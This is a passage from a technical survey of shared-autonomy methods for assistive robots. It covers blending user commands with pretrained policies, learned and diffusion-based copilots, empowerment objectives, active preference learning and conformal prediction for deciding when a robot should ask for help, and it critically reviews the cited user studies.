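The difficulty of the task may explain the change. In the grasping study, the two joysticks let people move the hand in every direction at once, and the blending system helped once the hand was near an object. In the feeding study, people had to switch modes to orient the fork. People mind giving up some control less when control is tedious. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people want aggressive help on hard tasks. But the two studies also differed in their participants and comparison methods, so no one can be sure that difficulty was the cause.

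### Blending with a pretrained policy

Both methods need a list of goals and a way to plan towards each. A vision-language-action model (VLA) needs neither, but it often fails when objects are not where they were in its training data. *SAPS*, published in June 2026, returns to the blending formula and uses a VLA called π0.5 as the robot's half:

executed motion = α · (VLA's motion) + (1 − α) · (person's motion)

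There is no goal inference. When the stick is still, α is 1 and the VLA has full control. When the person moves the stick, one of three rules sets the weight:

- Takeover: α = 0, so the person's command replaces the VLA's.
- Equal blending: α = 0.5.
- Agreement: α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 · cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

Under the agreement rule, α is 0.998 if the commands point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0.002 if they are opposite. The VLA therefore does the fine steering while the person roughly agrees with it, and yields control when the person steers the opposite way. All three rules apply to moving and turning the hand. A separate rule for the gripper prevents the VLA from immediately undoing a person's decision to open or close it.

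Fourteen able-bodied people tried the rules on two simulated tasks, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also did two tasks with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, which they watched through a webcam. They did each task three times with each rule and three times by teleoperation, without being told which rule was active. The success rates were:

| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
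|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

On the real arm, all three rules were significantly better than teleoperation, and people had to steer for less than half the time. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 53.8 with teleoperation and between 36.2 and 41.2 with the three rules. Nobody ranked teleoperation first. In simulation, only the agreement rule significantly improved success.

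Equal blending did no better than teleoperation in simulation, and people found it slightly more work. *SAPS* suggests this was probably because one task required people to keep moving in the opposite direction to the VLA. If the VLA moves left at full speed and the person pushes right at full speed, the commands cancel out and the robot stays still. This is close to the odd exception in Dragan and Srinivasa's proof, and it can happen whenever the weight is fixed at 0.5 and the policy keeps pushing against the person. Takeover avoids the problem by using only the person's command, and the agreement rule avoids it by reducing α almost to zero.

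The agreement rule does not solve the problem of the vase, though. If the person steers along (−1, 1) and the VLA along (1, 1), their directions are at right angles, so α is 0.5 and the arm again goes straight ahead. *SAPS* acknowledges that both forms of blending can cause collisions in this way. It advises backing away from the obstacle first, because pushing directly against the VLA does give the person control.

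Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm, although it doesn't mix the person's commands with the VLA's. It is a rapid form of traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns. Its success suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting a person move the arm out of a bad position to one from which the VLA can continue. The study is better evidence that any of the rules beats a VLA acting alone on tasks like these than that one rule is best. Its evidence on the best rule is weak because the rules ranked differently in simulation and on the real arm.

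How much the three rules improve on teleoperation depends on how hard teleoperation is. The participants had little sense of depth through a webcam, they had 50 seconds, and a trial ended if they knocked an object over. An expert in the same room as the arm succeeded every time by teleoperation on three other tasks. In simulation, an expert succeeded in 98.8% of trials by teleoperation on ten tasks, and in 92.6% to 97.4% with the three rules. The rules still saved that expert effort and time, since successful trials took 11 to 13 seconds on average instead of 46.

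A man with quadriplegia also tried the system at home, using large joysticks that he moved with his shoulders. With the VLA's help he was 15.5% faster on the real arm, with the same success rate. Yet he ranked teleoperation first both in simulation and on the real arm, where he rated his workload at 27.5 with teleoperation and at least 36.7 with every form of help. He was a very experienced robot operator and had no training with the new rules, so his case may be unusual. Still, his ratings suggest that assistive systems shouldn't be judged by speed and success alone, or by the ratings of able-bodied volunteers.

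### Guiding the policy instead of averaging with it

In *SAPS*, the VLA generates its motion without using the person's command, and the system mixes the two afterwards. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) brings the command in earlier. It also uses π0.5, which generates motions by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers and turns them, in small steps, into a short sequence of movements. At every step, Assistron nudges the unfinished sequence towards the person's command.

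The reasoning is Bayesian. Song and colleagues treat the command u as a noisy measurement of the motion a that the person has in mind:

P(a | u) ∝ P(u | a) · P(a)

P(a) is the range of motions that are plausible under the VLA, and P(u | a) is a bell curve around a. A narrower curve gives the person more authority because it keeps the result closer to their command.

Suppose the VLA assigns equal probability to passing the vase with a sideways motion of −1 (left) or +1 (right), and the person pushes weakly to the left, at −0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for the command, passing on the left becomes 11 times as likely as passing on the right. If the VLA had chosen the right, an equal blend would have given +0.35, which may well hit the vase. With guidance, the weak push instead helps select one of two good routes, as Trautman recommended. The real system only approximates this calculation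 because it has to run many times a second.

VLAs tend to get the hand near the right object and then fumble the grasp or the release, so Assistron also has a rule for involving the person at these points. A small neural network checks the wrist camera's images for signs that the hand is about to touch or release something. If it detects them and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the system suspends the gripper and prompts the person to take over that part. The person can intervene at any other time by moving the stick.

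Seventeen novices used Assistron to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. They gave spoken instructions in their own words and had seven minutes. On average they completed 91.3% of the subtasks with Assistron, 96.3% with a joystick alone and 13.7% by speaking to the VLA alone. They took slightly longer with Assistron than with the joystick (324.5 seconds against 305.9), but had to steer or speak for only 56.5% of the time.

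Assistron's help reduced effort without improving the result. Participants found it easier and less work than the joystick, and were more willing to use it again. They also rated it as faster, although it wasn't. But they trusted it less and felt less strongly that it did what they wanted. Participants in the 2015 grasping study made a similar trade-off with a much simpler robot.

Song and colleagues report that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron (r = 0.762). This is plausible, but the correlation probably overstates the effect. The time saved is the joystick time minus the Assistron time, so anyone who just had a bad run with the joystick will also appear to have saved a lot.

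They compared guidance with averaging on one task, opening the drawer and putting the grape in it. The arm took significantly shorter paths with guidance than with linear blending or the joystick alone, and guidance was significantly faster than the joystick. This supports the argument about multiple routes, though a single task cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

Guidance selects among motions the VLA is already likely to generate, so unlike takeover, it relies on the person wanting one of them. Someone who wants to lift the cup in a way the VLA would never generate has to push against all the motions it tends to produce. Song and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such commands and give the person plain joystick control.

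## Learning to assist without a list of goals

Bayesian goal inference and hindsight optimisation both start from a designer's list of goals, but for some tasks nobody can write one. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) gives the example of a pilot who tracks a herd of animals with a drone and turns to any animal that unexpectedly looks injured. The pilot could not have named that animal before take-off, and a drone that chose only among listed goals might keep steering back to the herd.

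### Learning from success and failure

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped three things that earlier methods needed: the list of goals, a model of how a person steers towards each one, and a model of how the machine moves. Their assistant, which they call a copilot, learns by trial and error. At each moment it receives its sensor readings together with the person's current command. Its reward has two parts:

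R = R_general + R_feedback

A programmer writes R_general, the part of the reward that covers what any user would want, such as not crashing. The user supplies R_feedback, perhaps by pressing a button after each attempt to signal success or failure. The copilot never receives the goal. But if attempts that begin with pushes to the left tend to succeed when the craft ends up on the left, a neural network trained on this reward will learn to go left when the user pushes left.

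The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, where s includes the person's command. An ordinary agent would always take the action with the highest Q. Reddy and colleagues avoided this because people steer by watching what their commands do, and if the copilot keeps overriding them, their commands become less informative. Their copilot instead discards the poor actions and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command. An action a survives if:

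Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ) · (Q(s, a*) − Q_min)

Here a* is the best action, Q_min is the value of the worst one, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The machine has full control when τ is 0 and the person has full control when τ is 1, which is the reverse of the blending weight. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the worst is worth 0 and τ is 0.4, so the threshold is 6. A command worth 7 goes through unchanged, even though a better action is available. If the command is worth 3, the copilot substitutes the most similar action worth at least 6.

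This rule never averages two motions. If steering left and steering right around a vase are both good, the person's choice stands.

Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The copilot's readings included the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the position of the flags. One simulated pilot was an expert program made to repeat its previous action 85% of the time, to simulate slow reactions. With the copilot's help, its rate of landing between the flags rose from 15% to 28.7%, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 18.6%. The copilot flying alone landed between the flags in 2.6% of attempts.

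Twelve people then each played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, in a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. With the copilot's help, all of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often. They also landed successfully more often than the copilot did by itself, but crashed more often too. Users found the copilot good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it steadied the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

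In a second study, four people flew a real quadrotor. They had to land it on a small pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about which object to face. The pilots saw only the camera's view and rarely reached the pad unaided. They succeeded significantly more often with the copilot, but Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

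The drone experiment is also weak evidence for the rule, because the person and the copilot were taking turns. The researchers set the tolerance τ to 1, which lets every command through, whenever the person pressed a key, and to 0 otherwise. The recorded inputs fit this pattern, since people first turned the drone to face the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad.

Neither study tested how well the method works when users judge success themselves. In the game, the signal depended on whether the craft had landed at the intended site, and in the quadrotor study the experimenter pressed the button. A user at home might forget to press the button, or count a clumsy success as a failure.

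Reddy considers the need for training data a major weakness, because practising with a physical robot burdens the user. The team reduced this burden by first training each copilot in simulation without a pilot, then refining it on data from the user. Much of the benefit may come from the first stage, since a copilot trained without any pilot helped the slow-reacting simulated pilot land in 29% of attempts, compared with 31% for one trained with that pilot.

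But the same copilot was almost useless (2%) to a simulated pilot that only pushed towards the landing site and left the flying to the copilot. A copilot trained with that pilot reached 46%, so individual training seems to matter most for people who use the controls in an unusual way. When a list of goals was available, adding Bayesian goal inference helped the slow-reacting pilot more than raw commands did, so a designer who has a good list should use it.

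### Denoising the person's command

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) also do without a reward in *To the Noise and Back*. They train a diffusion model using only recordings of competent behaviour towards many different goals, after deleting the goals from the recordings. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. This one turns noise into an action that an expert might take in the current situation.

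Starting from pure noise would ignore the person. The system therefore starts from the person's command a, adds some noise to it, and then removes the noise:

a_k = √ᾱ_k · a + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

The noise ε comes from a standard bell curve, and ᾱ_k falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps k increases. The model then performs k denoising steps. The ratio γ = k/K, where K is the total number of steps (50 in these experiments), determines how much the copilot changes the command.

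In the vase example, suppose experts pass equally often on the left (−1) and on the right (+1), and the person again pushes weakly to the left, at −0.3. Without noise, the command stays at −0.3. If ᾱ is 0.9, a perfect denoiser turns it into −1 about four times in five and into +1 otherwise. If ᾱ is 0.1, the noise hides almost all of the person's push, and the two results are about equally likely. More noise therefore makes the action more like the recorded ones but less faithful to the person's command.

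Simulated pilots showed the same trade-off. In Lunar Lander, their success rate rose with γ up to a point and then fell, because the copilot flew well but no longer to the right place. At γ = 0.4, a slow-reacting pilot's success rate rose from 21.3% to 75.0%. In a block-pushing task, the copilot made an expert program slightly worse. The program reached the right target in 99% of attempts alone and 94.7% with the copilot.

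Seventeen people also played Lunar Lander. They succeeded in 1.8% of attempts alone and 32.4% with the copilot, a highly significant difference. But the copilot may have contributed little beyond general flying skill. With its help, a simulated pilot that gave no commands succeeded in 27% of attempts and crashed in 19%, while the people crashed in 61%. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have differed in other ways. People's steering seems to have been more useful in a variant where the craft had to reach a point above the ground. With help, they succeeded in 34.7% of attempts there, compared with 19.7% for the pilot that gave no commands.

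Another 14 people used a real robot arm to put a ring-shaped object on one of two posts. With the copilot they succeeded every time, compared with 89% of the time without it, and took about 31% fewer time steps. They also preferred having its help. The task was easy, though, and with only two posts, a designer could easily have listed the goals.

The method assumes that whatever the person wants appears in the recordings. If every recorded reach ends at a cup, denoising will pull the hand away from a bowl and towards a cup, much as Bayesian inference does when the bowl is missing from its list of goals. Recording someone reaching for a bowl is easier than writing a cost function for it, but somebody still has to think of including the bowl. The recordings may also lack the awkward positions that a struggling user gets into. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but suspect it matters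 little in practice because corrected actions tend to bring the machine back to situations the recordings cover.

### Faster copilots

Denoising takes time, and fresh noise can send the arm the wrong way round the vase. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a consistency model. They train a diffusion model whose denoising path contains no randomness, then train a second network to jump to the end of that path in one step. They treat the person's command as an expert action that already contains noise, rather than adding noise to it. The amount of noise they assume plays the role of γ. In principle, this maps each command to the nearest expert action, so a weak push to the left always becomes a proper pass on the left.

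In Lunar Lander, the new copilot needed about 1 to 2 milliseconds per action, compared with 10 to 19 for the older method. Both fit within the 20 milliseconds that a 50 Hz control loop allows, so with networks this small the difference in success rate matters more than the difference in speed. In one test, a simulated pilot that acted at random 15% of the time inserted a peg into a hole in 24% of attempts alone, 28.3% with the older method and 71.7% with the new one. With a charger plug that had half a millimetre of clearance, the older method never succeeded, while the new one succeeded in 29% to 70% of attempts, depending on the pilot.

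The older method was still better for a Lunar Lander pilot whose commands were too weak (92.7% against 80.3%). The amount of training data may explain some of the other results. Yoneda and colleagues trained their Lunar Lander copilot on 10 million recorded steps, while Sun and colleagues used 200,000 for each simulated task.

Ten people then inserted real pegs while watching through a side-mounted camera, which removed their normal sense of depth. With the copilot, they succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 40 of 60 alone, and were about four seconds faster on average. With only ten extra successes and ten participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The speed of data collection is more striking, as two operators recorded all the demonstrations in an hour.

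Sun and colleagues warn that a copilot trained only on tidy expert recordings may reject movements that are safe but unconventional. They want future copilots to judge the user's skill from moment to moment and help less when the user is doing well.

Newer methods apply the same idea to large pretrained policies, so designers would not have to train a copilot for each task. *SAPS* describes one called Flow Reversal Steering, which takes a person's rough command and runs it backwards through the process the policy uses to generate motions. This finds a similar motion that the policy would produce.

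### Helping by giving the person more influence

A robot can also help without predicting or imitating anything. If heavy boxes block a hallway, it can clear a path and let the person decide where to go. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turn this into an objective by rewarding the robot for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens next:

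E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions starting in state s, and S_T is the final state. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different final states the person can reach. A person who can reach 8 places has 3 bits of empowerment, and a robot that opens a door to 8 more raises this to 4 bits. Opening a second door to the same places, or a door too small for the person, adds nothing.

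The robot's full reward is its ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a constant. Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides. The person could not move the blocks, but the robot could. It did not know which square the person wanted to reach. They ran 100 trials with each method:

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
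|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot mistakenly moved a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. A real person would probably try something else, so goal inference may fail less often with real people than it did in the experiment. Empowerment has a clearer drawback, because the person took nearly twice as many steps with it as with a short, correct list of goals.

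Computing empowerment for a machine that moves continuously is too slow to do while people are training with it, so Du and colleagues use a rough substitute. They simulate random sequences of actions from the current state and measure how widely the final states vary. In a user study, they added this measure to the copilot training that Reddy and colleagues had developed for Lunar Lander. The copilot learned to steady the craft, and users succeeded more often.

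### Having options and getting what one wants

Empowerment counts every reachable outcome equally, including ones the person would hate. A cup at the edge of a table has more possible futures than one in the middle, because it can fall off. Empowerment also falls when the person commits to something. A hovering craft has few options left once it lands, so a copilot that maximised empowerment alone would have an incentive to prevent the landing. In practice, the ordinary reward has to counteract this.

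*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) raises a related objection to the measure based on random actions, which need not help people reach the goals they want. It proposes effective empowerment, calculated from the way the person and the robot actually behave:

Σ γᵗ · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is the state at a random later time, and γ is now a discount factor that gives less weight to later terms. Suppose a person pushes left and right equally often. If each push always leads to the corresponding cup, the mutual information is 1 bit. It falls to 0.53 bits if each push leads there only 90% of the time, and to zero if the robot fetches the left cup whatever the person does.

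The method estimates this quantity in complex settings by training a network to distinguish states that followed an action from unrelated ones. The resulting assistants outperformed earlier methods on a harder version of the grid with blocks and could assist in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Researchers have since applied empowerment to coding assistants.

The paper also proves a link between influence and reward. For a noisily rational person and a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward the person obtains. But the proof assumes that every state is reachable, and it averages over people whose reward functions are spread evenly across all possibilities, so the bound does not necessarily hold for a particular person, such as one who wants the left cup.

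Because effective empowerment is calculated from people's actual behaviour, someone who always pushes left when they see the two cups has an effective empowerment of zero at that moment, even if they get the left cup every time. Their actions don't vary, so the outcome can't depend on them. The measure is therefore higher when people act in varied ways, which is not always when they are best served.

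Increasing one person's influence can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help a user can leave a bystander with almost no influence, so that whatever the bystander does leads to the same state. An assistant whose objective counts only its user's empowerment is not penalized for this.

### Users with disabilities

Diffusion copilots seem well suited to brain-computer interfaces because commands decoded from brain activity are noisy, and these copilots already treat each command as a noisy version of a good one. According to *SAPS*, shared control has enabled people to operate robot arms with many joints through electrodes implanted in the brain. Farhadi and colleagues describe a related system for stroke rehabilitation, in which brain signals trigger an exoskeleton that combines muscle signals with its own assistance.

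The studies of goal-free copilots above provide little evidence about such users. Their volunteers had average ages between 23 and 28, and their simulated pilots were expert programs with an added fault, such as occasional random actions. Someone whose signals drift as they tire makes persistent errors, and a copilot that has handled random errors may not handle persistent ones.

The results that do include disabled people also raise doubts about judging help by task success. The man with quadriplegia who used *SAPS* at home ranked plain teleoperation first, even though he was faster with help. *SAPS* also cites an earlier study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control even if they performed worse. A copilot rewarded only for completing the task would ignore that preference. Reddy and colleagues' tolerance could accommodate it, but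 somebody has to set the tolerance for each user. Reddy and colleagues chose theirs by judging the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player.

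## Learning preferences by asking

A robot arm can bring the right cup and still annoy its user by carrying it over a laptop or by making a slow detour around the laptop. To find out which the user minds more, the robot can show two ways of doing the task and ask which is better. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Sadigh and colleagues point out that people often struggle to demonstrate the motion they want, especially with an arm that has many joints, or to score a motion numerically.

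### From choices to a reward function

The usual method describes each motion, or trajectory, by a few features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w₁ · φ₁(ξ) + w₂ · φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, each φ is a feature, such as how long the motion takes, and each w is the weight this person gives to that feature. The designer supplies the features and the robot learns the weights. When the robot shows trajectories A and B, it assumes that the person picks A with probability:

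P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational model for two options with β equal to 1. After each answer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights under which that answer was more likely.

Suppose a path loses 1 point for every second of motion. For a careful user, it loses another 4 points for each second the cup spends above the laptop, while a hurried user doesn't mind. The robot considers both kinds of user equally likely. It shows the user a path that spends 1.1 seconds above the laptop and a detour that avoids the laptop but takes 2.2 seconds longer. For the careful user, the detour is better by 4.4 − 2.2 = 2.2 points, so they pick it with probability 0.9. For the hurried user, it is worse by 2.2 points, so the probability is 0.1. If the person picks the detour, the robot's belief that they are careful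 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second such answer raises it to 0.99.

Real weights can take any value, so the robot cannot list all the possibilities. It keeps a large random sample of plausible weights instead.

The weighted sum limits what the robot can learn. Someone might accept the cup passing over the laptop for a moment but object strongly to anything longer, and no fixed penalty per second can express that. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) use a statistical method that can fit a reward function of unknown shape. More flexible reward functions generally need more data, so asking good questions matters more.

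### Choosing the next question

An answer to a question with two options gives at most one bit of information, and often far less. Suppose a robot shows one path that clips the corner of a laptop for 0.2 seconds and another that avoids the laptop but takes 0.4 seconds longer. A careful user scores the longer path only 0.4 points higher and picks it with probability 0.6, while a hurried user picks it with probability 0.4.

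A robot can compare the two questions by their expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which reflects how hard the person finds the choice. Before either question, the robot assigns both answers equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so asking about the long stretch gains 0.53 bits. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so asking about the corner gains only 0.03 bits.

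Sadigh and colleagues instead scored each question by how much of the space of possible weights its answer was expected to rule out. Their method, volume removal, learned faster in a driving task than methods that did not choose or construct their questions. But in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that it can give the highest possible score to a question whose answer would reveal nothing, such as one that shows the same path twice. For two options, the score equals 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the robot's overall probabilities that the person will choose A or B. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever these probabilities are equal, as they are for the repeated-path question and for both laptop questions.

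Volume removal works in practice because the computer's search usually stops at some other question before it finds this useless one. It can still produce pairs that people can hardly tell apart. If the robot knows only that the person wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, it may ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the person may not be able to give one. Information gain avoids such pairs because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer.

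Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in simulated driving and object-tossing tasks and with 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also significantly preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Participants had first ranked the features by importance to encourage consistent answers. The method may therefore learn more slowly from people who have never thought about what they prefer.

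Planning a whole series of questions in advance is intractable, so the robot picks the best next question one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the robot chooses from a finite set of questions, this method gets at least 95% of the information in the best possible series if the robot asks about three times as many questions as that series contains.

### When a good question is hard to answer

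Information gain favours easy questions only if the model of the person correctly predicts which questions are easy. In the Bradley-Terry model, a choice is hard when the two rewards are close. But two paths that differ in speed, height, tilt and distance from the laptop can be hard to compare even if one is much better for that person. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also tried favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature.

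Questions also tend to get harder to answer as the robot learns. Suppose it has narrowed the penalty for being above the laptop to either 3.9 or 4.1 points per second. It might then ask the person to choose between one second above the laptop and a detour that takes four seconds longer. The person picks the detour with a probability of 0.48 or 0.52, depending on which penalty is right, and the answer provides about 0.002 bits of information.

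To decide when the robot should stop asking, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot asks about the long stretch above the laptop but not about the corner. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a user's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. In a related approach, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats close comparisons as unreliable and constructs informative questions that people can answer with confidence.

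A robot's surroundings can limit what it learns by asking. If there is no laptop on the table, comparing two paths cannot show how much the person minds the cup passing over a laptop. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the robot ask about imagined scenes. The system samples several sets of weights from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and looks for the most informative pair of trajectories. It repeats this in different imagined environments, for example by moving objects on a table or changing grass to gravel on a delivery route. In tests, it learned rewards more accurately from fewer questions than earlier methods, and users reported a lower mental workload. The method assumes that people judge an imagined scene by the same standards as a real one.

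A robot can also tell the person what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from demonstrations, in which people attend to some features and neglect others. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. A robot that assumes the demonstrator attended to every feature will become confident that the distance to people doesn't matter, and will have to use its first few questions to unlearn this.

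Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups before asking anything. For features that the person demonstrated consistently, the robot keeps what it has learned. For neglected features, it discards its estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the robot asks about them when it chooses questions by information gain. It also says which features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on those.

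In simulation, the revised starting belief improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the revised belief and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations carry a risk because, after giving one, the robot assumes that the person ignores every feature it did not mention. The simulated users did ignore those features, but a real person asked to focus on distance might still reject a path because the cup tilts, and the robot would wrongly attribute the choice to distance.

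### Asking during the task

A robot may also need to ask a question halfway through a job because an instruction has more than one reasonable meaning. Software agents that can ask for clarification face the same problem. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

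The KnowNo method plans with a language model, which proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the lettered options is right, and each option's score is the probability the model assigns to its letter. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person.

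A language model can give a wrong step a high score, so the scores alone are a poor guide to setting the threshold. KnowNo sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right step in each. If the designer wants the right step to pass the threshold 85% of the time, the basic version of the method ranks the model's 400 scores for the right steps from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. If that score is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both pass and the robot asks. If the bowls score 0.8 and 0.1 instead, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot picks it up without asking.

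This works because the score of the right step in a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. Ren and colleagues then lower the threshold slightly, keeping more options, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular 400 scenarios they collected. For a task with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score of any right step in the sequence.

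The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the language model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the planner still met its 85% target by asking for help more often, in 86% of scenarios compared with 67% for the original model.

It also depends on several other conditions. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, which may stop being true when a household buys new things or changes its habits. The person must answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. In an office-kitchen test, the planner chose correctly in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76% because it could not always carry out the chosen step. Asking still helped, since a robot that never asked completed the task in 51%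 of trials.

The 85% is also an average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet it while often being wrong about microwaves if it were almost always right about cups.

KnowNo still asks for help often. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person whose preferences were only partly stated in advance. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A comparison method that used the model's probabilities without calibration had to ask at 72% of steps to plan equally well. KnowNo also does not turn the answers into a reward function, so it may ask the same person the same question again. Ren and colleagues suggest combining it with active preference learning.

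### Learning from a yes or no

Robots can also learn during a task by proposing what to do next and seeing whether the person agrees. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this in a browser game. A human commander works with three simulated robot scouts that must cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The team aims to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. The commander knows how much each aim matters, as percentages that add up to 100, but cannot tell the scouts. In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it.

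The scouts start by giving each aim a weight of 25% and revise the weights after each round. Their algorithm assumes that people are more likely to accept a proposal that fits the true weights, and that people are trying to teach. The commander can respond with eight possible combinations of yes and no, and the scouts infer that the commander chose the one that would move their estimate closest to the truth. If the commander rejects a route that saves time and accepts one that investigates a device, those answers may be meant to teach the scouts about the weights as well as to judge the two routes.

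Yuan and colleagues designed their scouts to propose the plan they consider best, rather than choose proposals by information gain. The researchers argue that the most informative proposal is usually one the robots are unsure about, so it makes them look unreliable and hides what they currently believe. When the scouts propose their best plan instead, and all three ignore the suspicious devices, the commander can see that they have underestimated that aim. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, because no group had scouts that chose proposals by information gain.

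Yuan and colleagues varied how much the scouts explained. They analysed 135 students, randomly assigned to three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a sentence about the main benefit of each proposal. The third saw all of this and a fuller account that covered each proposal's costs and how the scouts' weights were changing. The researchers then compared the scouts' ranking of the four aims with the true one, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

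| Group | Agreement with the true ranking (τ) | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The four aims form six pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.5 means 75%. Both kinds of explanation significantly improved the scouts' estimates, and the difference appeared within the first quarter of the game. The scouts used the same learning algorithm in every group, so the improvement must have come from people giving more useful answers when they understood the proposals.

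The full explanation did not significantly improve the scouts' learning over the brief one, although it took players about ten minutes longer. But it helped players understand the scouts. In the second half of the game, players who saw it estimated the scouts' weights significantly better than the other groups did. Players who saw only proposals did not get better at this during the game. Trust did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

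Yuan and colleagues call the weights the user's values, but they are closer to preferences, because they rank the aims of a single mission. The researchers also assigned the weights to the players, so the study shows that people can communicate priorities they already know through yes-or-no answers, but not that robots can discover what people care about. That is harder because people may not know how they would trade one aim against another. The analysis left out 13 players as statistical outliers, which may make the results look more uniform than they were.

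### One reward function for everyone, or several

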